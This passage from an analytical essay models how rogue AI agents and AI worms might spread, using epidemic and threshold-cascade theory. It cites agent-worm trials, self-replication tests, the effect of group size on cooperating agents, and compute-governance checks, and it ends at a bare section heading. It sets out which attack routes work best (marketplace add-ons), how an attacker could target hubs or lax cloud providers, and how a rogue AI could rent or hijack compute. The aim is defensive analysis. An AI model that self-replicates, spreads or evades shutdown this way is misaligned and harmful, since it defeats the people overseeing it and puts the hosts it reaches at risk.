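A single case is not enough to estimate b, but it shows which part of the chain to measure. After an attack, a supplier's reach is usually easy to see, but the rare customer that opens the way to another supplier may go unnoticed. Defenders should therefore pay special attention to customers that are also suppliers. They can also reduce the number of organisations infected per supplier by limiting each supplier's access to the data it needs and making access tokens expire quickly.

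AI agents can also be attacked through their suppliers. In the *AgentWorm* trials, the most successful route was an add-on from a shared marketplace, which worked in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Add-ons worked in 53% of trials even against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model overall. They also spread further, because agents passed on the same file instead of rewriting the instruction. In tests limited to five steps, chains averaged 4.8 steps with add-ons and 3.0 with direct messages.

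### When one exposure is not enough

The models so far assume that one successful exposure is enough for infection. This seems to fit the document experiments, in which 90% of the assistants infected after the start were infected by the first infected document they read. But some decisions depend on how many others have already made them. A company might refuse to give an AI system control of its payments when one partner has done so, but agree when five have. A rogue AI that needed such consent would spread by a different rule, because one exposure might not be enough.

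The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this rule in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). If one person in a crowd of 100 will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99, then everyone ends up rioting. If the person who would have joined after one rioter instead waits for two, only the first person riots. The average willingness to riot is almost the same in both crowds, so knowing the average isn't enough to predict the outcome.

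R0 fails in such cases because it counts how many others a single infected member infects. If every member needs two infected contacts to become infected, a single one infects nobody, so R0 is zero, but a large enough initial group can still infect the whole population. Suppose each organisation in a large random network has ten fixed partners and adopts a practice once two of them have. If 0.5% of organisations start with the practice, adoption stalls at about 0.7%. If 1% start with it, almost all organisations eventually adopt it. An R0 of zero would therefore not mean that defenders were safe from an attacker that could take over 1% of organisations at the same time.

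Duncan Watts (2002), in *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks*, studied networks whose members adopt a behaviour once a certain fraction of their contacts has done so. With a threshold of 18%, one adopter is enough to convince a member with five contacts or fewer, while a hub with 100 contacts needs 18. A small start can therefore set off a large cascade only if the easily convinced members are connected to each other. In a simple random network with this threshold, large cascades are possible when members have an average of between about 1 and 5.8 contacts. Adding links beyond that point stops cascades, whereas it would worsen the spread of an ordinary epidemic, because one adopter then makes up too small a share of most members' contacts to convince them.

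Centola and Macy (2007) showed in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* that a few long-distance links, which help a disease jump between distant groups, may do little to spread behaviour that needs confirmation from several sources, because one adopter is not enough to convince anybody in a distant group. Such behaviour spreads through groups whose contacts overlap, so that members hear about it from several others. Cutting rare links between industries would therefore do less to stop it than to stop a worm. Repeated messages from one adopter do not replace several adopters, unless an attacker can make the messages appear to come from separate organisations.

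The closest evidence for AI systems comes from agents rather than organisations. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same word. The agents followed response patterns taken from four language models and remembered their last five meetings. Once a population of 10,000 had agreed on one word, the researchers replaced some agents with committed ones that always used the other word. They then measured how many were needed to change the whole population's choice. In the network with the largest hubs, the median results were:

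| Position of the committed agents | Share needed |
|---|---|
| Best-connected members | 3% |
| Random members | 16% |
| Least-connected members | 35% |

An attacker who controlled the hubs would thus need less than a fifth as many agents as one whose agents were placed at random. For most of the models, populations were also easier to change when agents were connected in a network than when every agent could meet every other, so tests that allow every pairing can overstate how robust a group of agents is.

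In the game, agents made a harmless choice between words and gained by agreeing with whomever they met. They would probably be harder to win over to a plan that conflicted with their training or their owners' instructions. Passaro and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the share needed ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the language model, compared with 25% in an experiment with people. So no single percentage can serve as a safety limit for all agents, let alone for companies, where managers, contracts and laws also affect decisions.

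The spread of hardening may also depend on thresholds. A company may be reluctant to pay for strict limits on its AI agents while none of its competitors do, but accept them once most have. Early adopters scattered across many industries could convince nobody, even if the same number in one industry would be enough to convince the rest of it. A regulator with money to support a hundred companies might therefore get more hardening by choosing companies that deal with each other than by choosing at random. This would leave other industries unprotected at first, so it makes sense only if the practice later spreads beyond the first group.

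## Attackers that adapt and cooperate

The basic threshold formula describes an infection that always attacks the same way and meets hosts at random. A rogue AI could instead try other ways into a host, find new flaws after defenders have fixed the old ones, choose its targets, and pool the work of many agents. Each of these abilities changes R or the coverage defenders need.

### A wider repertoire

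Suppose an attacker knows 50 paths into a host and each works on 2% of hosts, independently of the others. A host resists all 50 with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so 64% of hosts are open to at least one. If the attacker can reach 20 hosts before removal, R is 0.4 with a single path and 12.7 with all 50. Critical coverage rises from zero to 92%, and a host now counts as hardened only if all 50 paths fail on it.

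Closing paths one at a time achieves little at first. When defenders have closed 25 of the 50 paths everywhere, 40% of hosts are still open to attack and R is 7.9. R falls below 1 only when they have closed 48.

Trying many paths takes time, though. Suppose an attacker can make 1,000 attempts before it is removed. It takes over about 20 hosts whether it tries one path on each of 1,000 hosts or tries up to all 50 paths on each of about 31 hosts, moving to the next host after each success. Knowing many paths therefore raises R only if the attacker would otherwise run out of hosts, as it might inside a company network, or if it can quickly tell which path is open.

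These results change if the flaws are correlated. Neglected hosts tend to have many flaws, and in the extreme case all 50 paths work on the same 2% of hosts, so R stays at 0.4. In a milder case, only a neglected tenth of hosts have any of the flaws, and each path works on a fifth of them. Each path still works on 2% of all hosts, but only 10% of hosts are open to attack, so R is 2. Defenders who can identify the neglected hosts have to harden only half of them, or 5% of all hosts, to bring R down to 1.

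An attacker can open more hosts if the flaws overlap less than they would if they were independent. If no host had more than one of the flaws, 50 paths that each work on 2% of hosts would together open every host. Software diversity tends to reduce this overlap, so it offers less protection against an attacker with a method for each product.

Attackers benefit when defences tend to fail together. If two layers rely on the same login system, one flaw there may defeat both. *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (Kennedy and Read, 2017) describes a similar failure in farmed fish. A vaccine against the bacterium *Yersinia ruckeri* protected fish in several ways, but a single mutation could defeat many of them at once, and this happened separately in four lineages.

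### Protection that has to be renewed

A vaccinated child usually stays immune to measles, but a patched computer becomes vulnerable again when somebody finds a new flaw. Suppose that a host stays protected for 60 days on average before a flaw that matters appears, and that its owner then takes 20 days to fix it. The host is protected for 60 of every 80 days, or 75% of the time. If hosts lose protection at different times, a quarter of them are vulnerable on any given day, so R is a quarter of R0 and stays below 1 only if R0 is below 4. In general, the limit is

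R0 < 1 + (days protected / days to fix)

The formula also gives a deadline for fixing each flaw:

| R0 | Deadline if protection lasts 60 days | Deadline if protection lasts 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 days | 10 days |
| 4 | 20 days | 3.3 days |
| 15 | 4.3 days | 17 hours |
| 72 | 20 hours | 3.4 hours |

An attacker that finds flaws six times as fast therefore leaves defenders a sixth of the time to fix each one.

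The assumption that hosts lose protection at different times is optimistic, because a flaw in a widely used program exposes every host that runs it on the same day. If all hosts are open for the same 20 days and each generation of infections takes one day, an R0 of 3 means that a single case can lead to more than 6,000 new ones in the eighth generation alone, even though the average R over the whole cycle is a seemingly safe 0.75. Protecting all hosts 75% of the time is then less effective than protecting 75% of hosts at all times. *A spatial vaccination strategy to reduce the risk of vaccine-resistant variants* makes the related point that a resistant COVID-19 mutation that arises in any country will eventually reach all the others, so each country's protection depends on infections elsewhere.

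*Vaccination strategies when vaccines are scarce* notes that distancing, contact tracing and isolation hold back new variants of a virus as well as the original. In simulations from *Vaccines Alone Cannot Slow the Evolution of SARS-CoV-2*, vaccinating everybody several times a year did not prevent new immune-evading strains if transmission stayed high. Limits on connections and fast removal of infected hosts likewise hold back an unknown attack, as long as defenders can recognise an infected host by its behaviour.

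### Lessons from vaccine escape

Pathogens often evolve resistance to drugs but rarely to vaccines. Within six years of penicillin's introduction, most samples of *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to it, whereas most human vaccines still work after decades. Kennedy and Read give two reasons. Vaccines act before an infection has grown large, so the pathogen has few chances to mutate and pass on its mutations. They also prompt the immune system to attack many parts of the pathogen at once, and the mix of targets differs from person to person. After a tetanus booster, for example, a healthy person has about 100 distinct antibodies against the toxin.

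Defenders of computers could copy both features. They could remove attackers before many copies are searching for new flaws. They could also combine unrelated defences on each host and vary the combination between hosts. A trick that defeats one defence would then fail on hosts that have another behind it, and on hosts that never used that defence.

Vaccines have failed where these features were missing. Vaccines against Marek's disease, which affects chickens, prevented illness but not infection or transmission, so the virus kept multiplying in vaccinated birds and overcame two generations of vaccines. The agents that *AgentWorm* calls asymptomatic carriers pose a similar problem.

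Kim and Shim (2026), in *Breakthrough infections and incomplete vaccine efficacy drive pathogen immune escape*, ask whether wider use of a weak vaccine could make escape more likely. Their model uses values for whooping cough, including an R0 of 5.5. They measure the pressure towards escape by the number of infected people, counting each infection in a vaccinated person twice because the pathogen gains more there from evading the vaccine. If the vaccine is poor at preventing both infection and symptoms, vaccinating everybody can at most double this pressure, a limit that comes directly from the double counting. They call the measure heuristic. With their standard values, wider coverage always reduced the pressure, and the modelled pressure is zero whenever R is 1 or less.

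This last result does not carry over to a rogue AI. A pathogen has to infect hosts to evolve, but an attacker can test new methods on its own copy of a program, where no defender is watching. A new variant of a virus also often disappears because its carrier infects nobody, whereas an agent can send a new method to every other copy of itself at once, as the Toronto worm's copies did with stolen passwords. Keeping R below 1 limits how many agents search for flaws but does not stop them searching, so the good record of vaccines is probably too optimistic a guide.

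### Defenders with the same tools

AI can also find flaws for defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American participants with 267 Chinese firms that could not use the model. Relative to those firms, the participants' flaw disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 more per participant each month. The participants fixed flaws reported by outsiders no more slowly than before.

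Attackers do not seem to have benefited from the extra disclosures. Both before and after the launch, the participants disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. With numbers this small, Mosk can rule out a doubling of exploitation but not a moderate change. It is also unclear whether defenders got ahead of attackers. If they did, the number of exploited flaws should eventually fall.

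Other evidence is less encouraging. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. By early November, Anthropic said Glasswing had found 37,966 flaws. Its public register listed 5,276 validated flaws, and 217 of those had a public fix. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 findings to the register but only 15 fixes. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, had examined 34 of the 45 reports Anthropic sent him and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

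The two results are compatible because Mosk measured only flaws that large companies had already disclosed, while many of the reports in Garrity's count went to open-source projects, some of which volunteers maintain. Mosk acknowledges that other flaws may remain undisclosed because too few people are available to fix them. After the project's first month, Bug.hr's *Projekt Glasswing pronalazi softverske rupe brže nego što ih itko stigne krpati* reported that open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of 530 reported flaws. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Well-staffed projects can do much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model found in one version of Firefox, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

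AI could also write the fixes, but Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that two leading models rarely produced fully correct patches for six serious flaws. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw. The test, by the security company 1Password, was small and used deliberately difficult cases, but it suggests that some hosts might look hardened when they are not.

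In the earlier example, suppose writing the fix takes 10 of the 20 days and installing it takes the other 10. If AI reduced the writing time to zero, the limit on R0 would rise from 4 to 7. Finding half the flaws before attackers did would also raise it to 7, because protection would last 120 days instead of 60. Both improvements together would raise it to 13. To go further, owners would have to install fixes faster, and Mosk's data do not show whether or when they installed any. Verizon's median of 32 days for devices at the edge of company networks suggests that slow installation could easily cancel the gain.

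### Attackers that choose their targets

Mosk also followed people outside these companies who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Those who had worked only on the participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch, and these people are not attackers, but attackers have a similar reason to move on when one group of targets becomes harder to attack.

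Herd immunity works partly because an attacker wastes attempts on hardened hosts. With an R0 of 4 and 90% coverage, nine out of ten attempts meet a hardened host and R is 0.4. An attacker that can tell which hosts are unhardened wastes no attempts, so R stays at 4 until unhardened hosts become scarce. In a population of 10,000, 90% coverage would limit the outbreak to 1,000 hosts but would not prevent it.

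Most attackers would have only partial information. If they direct a share s of their attempts at hosts they know to be unhardened and make the rest at random, then

R = R0 × (1 − c × (1 − s))

and critical coverage is (1 − 1/R0)/(1 − s). This is the formula for imperfect hardening with an efficacy of 1 − s, so good information about targets harms defenders as much as hardening that fails with probability s. At an R0 of 4, critical coverage is 75% if s is zero, 83% if s is 10%, and 94% if s is 20%. If s is above 25%, no coverage is enough, except when so few unhardened hosts remain that the attacker can't find them.

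Information matters most to a slow attacker such as an AI-driven worm, because a quick check of a host's software version could save it hours of wasted work. Defenders can make such checks less useful by hiding version numbers or setting up decoys that look unhardened.

An attacker can also seek out hubs. In the earlier network with one-way links, each hub could reach 100 nodes and each ordinary node 4, but R was only 0.44 because just 5% of takeovers happened to hit hubs. If the attacker steers a share h of its takeovers to hubs without changing their total number, R becomes

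0.05 × (100h + 4 × (1 − h))

which reaches 1 when h is one in six. If half of the takeovers are hubs, R is 2.6.

### A critical number of agents

So far, each infected host has acted alone, and R has not depended on how many others are infected. Crawley and Tanaka examine what happens if agents cooperate. N agents then work together on one attempt to gain access to more computers, and the attempt succeeds with probability p(N). If μ is the fraction of agents lost during each attempt and κ is the number that a success adds for every existing agent, the condition for growth has the same form as for agents that act alone:

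p(N) > μ/κ

If the agents made separate attempts, doubling the population would double both gains and losses, so its size would not affect whether it grew. When the agents cooperate, p rises with N, so a small population may shrink while a larger population of the same agents grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer in poisoned water than a goldfish alone.

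To find out how p rises with N, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that each further step into the tree solves the same fraction of the cases still unsolved, that each step multiplies the work required, and that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work. The probability of failure then falls slowly as the population grows:

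1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success probability in the largest population tested, N₀ is the size of that population, and β (beta) is the collaboration gain. Setting p(N) equal to the required success probability, μ/κ, gives the critical population:

N = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their main example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035. Doubling the number of agents cuts the probability of failure by only 2.4%. The critical population is

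16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

In this model, R is p(N) divided by the required success probability, so it changes with the number of agents:

| Agents | Success probability | R |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.78 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1,200 | 23% | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.41 |

A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see them die out, although a population of 1,200 of the same agents could grow. Critical coverage also rises with the size of the outbreak. If hardening reduces every success probability in proportion to coverage, critical coverage is zero against 16 agents and 29% against 10,000. As the population grows without limit, p approaches 1, R approaches 5, and critical coverage approaches 80%.

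### How far the critical population can move

Because p rises so slowly, a small change in any of the inputs moves the critical population a long way:

| Change to the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Required success probability of 0.30 instead of 0.20 | About 21,000 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.07 instead of 0.035 | 86 |
| Success probability of 0.15 instead of 0.10 for 16 agents | 90 |

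If defenders remove agents one and a half times as fast, the critical population becomes 45 times as large. But a new model that succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10% would reduce it to a fifth. The figure of 463 is therefore not an estimate of how many agents are dangerous.

Crawley and Tanaka describe their model as a toy. It assumes that the mix of agents stays the same as the population grows, that a larger population is no easier to detect, and that useful work grows as fast as the number of agents. If agents duplicate some of each other's work, the critical population in one of their variants is 1,714. If coordination takes so much effort that a large group does less useful work than a small one, the population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 agents.

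The most questionable assumption is that the gain from a success is proportional to the size of the population. If a tenth of the agents are lost during each attempt and a success adds half as many agents as already exist, the population breaks even when 20% of attempts succeed. But a success by 463 agents must then provide enough computing capacity for about 230 more, and a success by 10,000 agents enough for 5,000 more. A cloud account with a very large budget might provide that, but a single server would not. If each success added only ten agents regardless of the population's size, 463 agents with a 20% chance of success would gain two on average during each attempt and lose 46, so cooperation would not lead to runaway growth.

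There is also very little evidence for the value of β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to results that OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on two benchmarks, one of which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. Neither benchmark tests whether agents can add more agents. On the software benchmark, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the model did. With the other values in the example unchanged, that range gives a critical population between about 90 and 1,800. Each fit uses only three points, and many other curves would fit them too.

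Biologists have measured a threshold of this kind. Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR, and some phages, the viruses that attack bacteria, carry genes that block it. Landsberger, Gandon and colleagues (2018), in *Anti-CRISPR Phages Cooperate to Overcome CRISPR-Cas Immunity*, found that a phage often fails to infect an immune bacterium but weakens it enough for a later phage to succeed. In one experiment, phages with a strong blocking gene spread if there were more than about 100,000 at the start, or one per 1,000 bacteria, and died out if there were fewer. Phages with a weaker gene needed about 100 times as many. When the bacteria had stronger immunity, both thresholds rose about tenfold.

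The phage experiment shows that failed attacks can help later ones. A failed break-in that yields a password could help other agents in the same way, and hardened hosts would then be safer against a few attackers than against many. The experiment does not test Crawley and Tanaka's equation for p(N), because these phages do not plan together.

Tests on a narrow range of sizes can miss such a threshold. *Density-dependence and within-host competition in a semelparous parasite of leaf-cutting ants* found that low doses of a fungus killed no more ants than a harmless solution did, while higher doses killed many more. According to the paper, this effect shows up only if researchers test a wide enough range of doses. The published results for AI agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, although OpenAI has used about 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem. Crawley and Tanaka therefore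 propose that laboratories increase the number of agents step by step in a controlled environment, measure how success changes, and repeat the tests for every new model.

If a critical population exists, defenders do not have to remove every agent at once. In the example, reducing 1,000 agents to 400 would make the population shrink, though slowly at first because R would be 0.98. In an ordinary epidemic with R above 1, the same reduction would only delay growth. Cutting communication could work even better. By splitting the 1,000 agents into ten groups of 100 that could not share work, defenders would lower R from 1.11 to 0.78 without removing any agents. Keeping the groups separate may be difficult, though, since OpenAI's agents have already used more than one unplanned channel.

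## What coverage would stop a rogue AI

Nobody has measured R for a rogue AI outside a laboratory, so defenders have no single coverage figure to aim for. The experiments do provide a range of values to try in the formula for critical coverage:

| R0 | Perfect hardening | 97% efficacy | 90% efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 34% | 37% |
| 4.2 | 76% | 79% | 85% |
| 21 | 95% | 98% | 106% (impossible) |
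| 32 | 97% | 99.9% | 108% (impossible) |

These figures are illustrations. The 1.5 is the crude value for the worm that Guan and colleagues tested. The other three are projections from *AgentWorm*, and the 4.2 covers only a single cycle of contacts. The formula also assumes even mixing. Hardening hubs first could lower the percentages a lot, and clusters of unhardened hosts could raise them.

Defenders mainly need a better estimate of R0 at the low end of its range, where an increase from 1.5 to 4.2 raises critical coverage from a third of the population to three quarters. At the high end they need a better estimate of efficacy, because a drop from 97% to 90% makes containment by hardening alone impossible, while an increase in R0 from 21 to 32 raises critical coverage with perfect hardening by less than two percentage points.

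### Faster removal instead of more coverage

If R0 is 21, halving the time until removal lowers R0 to 10.5 and critical coverage from 95% to 90%. This doubles the share of hosts that can safely stay unhardened, from 4.8% to 9.5%. In a population of ten million hosts, about 476,000 fewer would need hardening.

| Time until removal | R0 | Critical coverage, perfect hardening | Critical coverage, 90% efficacy |
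|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 21 | 95% | 106% (impossible) |
| One half | 10.5 | 90% | 100.5% (impossible) |
| One quarter | 5.3 | 81% | 90% |
| One eighth | 2.6 | 62% | 69% |
| One sixteenth | 1.3 | 24% | 26% |

Each halving of removal time reduces the required coverage by twice as many percentage points as the one before. Speeding up removal slightly therefore helps little, but automating it may greatly reduce the hardening needed. If hardening is 90% effective, even full coverage is not enough until removal becomes slightly more than twice as fast.

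Average removal times can mislead, because the infections that nobody notices last longest. Suppose operators learn to remove half of all infected hosts ten times as fast but never spot the other half, which stay infected as long as before. The average infectious time falls only to 55% of its old value, so R0 falls from 21 to 11.6. Removing every infected host ten times as fast would have cut R0 to 2.1. Finding more of the infected hosts would therefore lower R0 more than removing the already detected ones even faster.

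### Attacks that do not need to spread

Herd immunity protects an unhardened host only if the infection has to reach it through other hosts. Vaccinated neighbours don't protect an unvaccinated person from tetanus, the usual exception in medicine, because people catch it from bacteria in soil rather than from each other.

A rogue AI with a lasting base, such as a group of servers that nobody shuts down, could attack in the same way. If defenders perfectly hardened 99.9% of ten million hosts, even an infection with an R0 of 32 would have an R of about 0.03, and each outbreak would end almost immediately. But 10,000 hosts would still be vulnerable, and the base could attack every one it could reach without needing infected hosts to spread the attack.

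At ten probes a second, about Code Red's speed, a single machine could try all ten million hosts in 12 days and find the vulnerable ones. Taking them over would be slower. The starting machine in the Toronto experiment caused about 3.3 infections a day. At that rate, one machine would need eight years to take over 10,000 hosts, while 100 such machines would need a month.

Coverage has no threshold against direct attacks. Each hardened host removes one possible victim and does nothing to protect the others. Raising coverage from 99% to 99.9% still reduces the number of open hosts from 100,000 to 10,000, even though both levels are well past critical coverage for every value in the table above.

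R still matters, because hosts that the base takes over can infect others. While there are plenty of unhardened hosts left, the number infected settles at

direct takeovers per day × days until removal / (1 − R)

If the base directly infects ten hosts a day and each stays infected for five days, about 100 hosts are infected at any time when R is 0.5, and about 500 when R is 0.9. Keeping R low limits the damage, but the infection lasts as long as the base does.

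Criminals have already tried to launch attacks using AI models that other people left open to the internet, which means they need no AI hardware of their own. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes how the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The operators of an attack tool mistook it for a real one and sent it their full instructions, which told the model to look for new targets and attack them for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so we know what the operators wanted but not how often the tool succeeds.

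Many hosts cannot be attacked directly from the internet. An office laptop behind a firewall, or an agent that reads only its colleagues' files, is exposed mainly through its neighbours, so the herd immunity threshold is still a sensible target for such hosts. For hosts that anyone on the internet can contact, defenders should instead count how many remain vulnerable and assess what an attacker could do with them.

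How much harm an AI could do from such a position is disputed. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked machines). He warned that the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. His forecast does not include a measured rate of spread.

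Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes two sceptics on the Hugging Face attack. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said the agents had done what their training rewarded and that the isolation around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called the attack a case of negligence. If they are right, better isolation at a few AI companies could prevent many first cases, though it would not lower R.

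### Renting computers instead of breaking into them

A rogue AI might not have to take over any computer. In 2024 METR described a threat model called rogue replication, in which future AI systems might obtain computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down (summarised in Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that such a system would need to earn money to pay for this.

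Hardening other people's computers would not stop an AI that pays for its own. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, told Gulf News that an AI might run on an outside cloud service where nobody would turn it off, either because it was paying the bill itself or because the people paying did not know it was there.

Renting hardware to run a copy of an AI is not expensive. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests runs on two Nvidia H100 chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The two smaller models that copied themselves to a new server each run on a single older chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. A copy of the large model would therefore have to earn $120 to $192 a day to cover its rent, and a copy of a small one $24 to $48. A copy that earned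 twice its rent could pay for a second copy, and this kind of growth would not depend on coverage. Whether an AI could earn that much for long without anybody noticing is an open question.

Even this limit disappears when a worm runs on its victims' machines, because, as Guan and colleagues point out, each further infection then costs the attacker nothing. The worm runs its own model, so no AI company can refuse it service. Defenders cannot stop it by removing any single infected GPU machine, since each one runs a copy of the model.

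The main obstacle for an AI trying to rent servers has been proving its identity. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites tests in which models could set up servers at cloud providers but had particular trouble with identity checks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (August 2025) lists the same weakness, along with difficulty keeping copies running reliably and getting past realistic security. Models have since become much better at some parts of replication. Success rates in Palisade's tests rose from 6% to 81% between two versions of Claude, but those tests did not include identity checks.

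### Policing the providers

The usual reply is that few people or organisations own computers able to run advanced AI, so governments could police the owners. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis propose strict identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelancing websites. They also suggest tracing the hardware a rogue AI is running on and campaigning to persuade people not to cooperate with it. As long as the AI is confined to data centres, they think shutting it down is fairly simple technically.

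Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By that estimate, checks at these five companies would cover most of it.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power in January 2026 at the equivalent of 15 million H100 chips. The 29% outside the five companies would equal more than four million H100s. Epoch AI also attributes a significant minority of all AI computing power to owners that it does not break down in full. If governments could police 99.9% of the total, the remaining 15,000 H100 equivalents could still run about 7,500 copies of Palisade's largest model. With a thousandth of the world's AI computing power, these copies would probably struggle to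 keep up with the leading AI companies, but they could survive and keep attacking.

The same model of spread applies to rented copies, with identity checks in place of hardening:

R = applications per day × share that pass the checks × days until the provider closes the account

Suppose each copy can apply for one new account a day, 10% of applications succeed, and providers take 30 days to close an account. Then R is 3. Stricter checks that let only 3% through would lower R to 0.9. Closing accounts within a week instead would lower it to 0.7.

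Uneven checks would undo much of this. Suppose 19 providers out of 20 let 1% of applications through and the other lets 40% through. R is 0.9 if copies apply at random but 12 once they have learned which provider is lax, at least until that provider runs out of chips. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a similar concern about break-ins in September 2026, when he warned that the next agents to go rogue would try to take over a neocloud, a smaller provider that specialises in AI chips, because neoclouds have limited security. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* also reports that CoreWeave says it builds security into its whole system and that Nebius has added protection from a security company.

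Existing and proposed checks mostly target much larger customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would make large cloud providers verify customers who exceed a set amount of computing power and refuse anyone they could not verify. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule with similar duties, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule is meant to stop companies from China and other restricted countries from training advanced models on American chips abroad, not to stop rogue AI, but it makes data centres investigate who owns and controls their customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must treat a data centre's failure to provide enough information as a warning sign.

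The American rule applies when a data centre gives one such company access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A rogue AI could run 375 copies of Palisade's largest model on that many chips, and it could rent the chips two at a time from different providers. A threshold low enough to catch this would also catch students and small companies, so the checks would have to be cheap and quick.

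Barnett is less hopeful in *The Closing Window* than the 2025 proposal might suggest, and considers it far easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain the model afterwards. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a handful can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and nobody knows how to verify that every copy has been deleted. Smuggled chips may also leave no formal records.

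If containment failed, the remaining options would be drastic. In a preliminary study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer looked at three ways to fight a rogue AI that had spread around the world: setting off an electromagnetic pulse at high altitude, shutting down the global internet, and sending specialised AI against it. Barnett notes that even the most extreme measures might fail, for instance because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

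### Why voluntary coverage stalls

Self-interest holds back voluntary hardening in the same way as vaccination. In Bauch and Earn's 2004 model of childhood vaccination, described in *Disease Control through Voluntary Vaccination Decisions Based on the Smoothed Best Response*, parents who consider only their own child may refuse a vaccine because of possible side effects. Such choices may lead to coverage that differs from what is best for the population, according to *Exploring Voluntary Vaccinating Behaviors using Evolutionary N-person Threshold Games*.

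An example with computers shows where coverage stalls. Suppose that hardening a host costs its owner $1,000, a takeover costs $10,000, hardening is perfect and R0 is 5. Owners pay only if they think an unhardened host has more than a 10% chance of infection. At the critical coverage of 80% that chance is practically zero, so owners stop before they get there. How long before depends on how likely they think an outbreak is:

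| Chance of an outbreak, in the owners' opinion | Coverage they reach | Share of all hosts infected if an outbreak happens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79% | 2% |
| 20% | 72% | 14% |
| 11% | 47% | 48% |
| 10% | 0% | 99% |

If owners are certain that an outbreak will come, coverage stops just short of the threshold. If they put the chance at 10%, nobody pays for protection, because even an owner sure to be infected in an outbreak would expect to lose only $1,000.

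The waste is largest near the threshold. At 79% coverage, hardening one more host would prevent about 1.9 infections on average, but only 0.1 of them on that host. The owner would spend $1,000 to save an expected $1,000, while everyone together would save about $19,000. This matches Kermack and McKendrick's result for populations just above the threshold.

There is evidence that people can do better. Lim and Zhang (2020), in *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, found that participants in a laboratory game voluntarily reached herd immunity because the threat of an epidemic was credible. They attribute this partly to how steeply the risk rises once coverage is too low. The risk in the table also rises steeply. A fall in coverage from 79% to 72% raises an unhardened host's risk in an outbreak from 10% to 50%. But companies have never experienced a large outbreak of rogue AI, and many may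 think one too unlikely to justify paying for hardening.

If a rogue AI can attack every exposed host from its base, herd immunity is useless, but owners have a stronger reason to protect themselves because they can't rely on other people's hardening. In the example, every owner who expected a direct attack with a probability above 10% would pay for hardening. Owners would still ignore the harm that their machines could do to others.

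### Rebates, mandates, updates and liability

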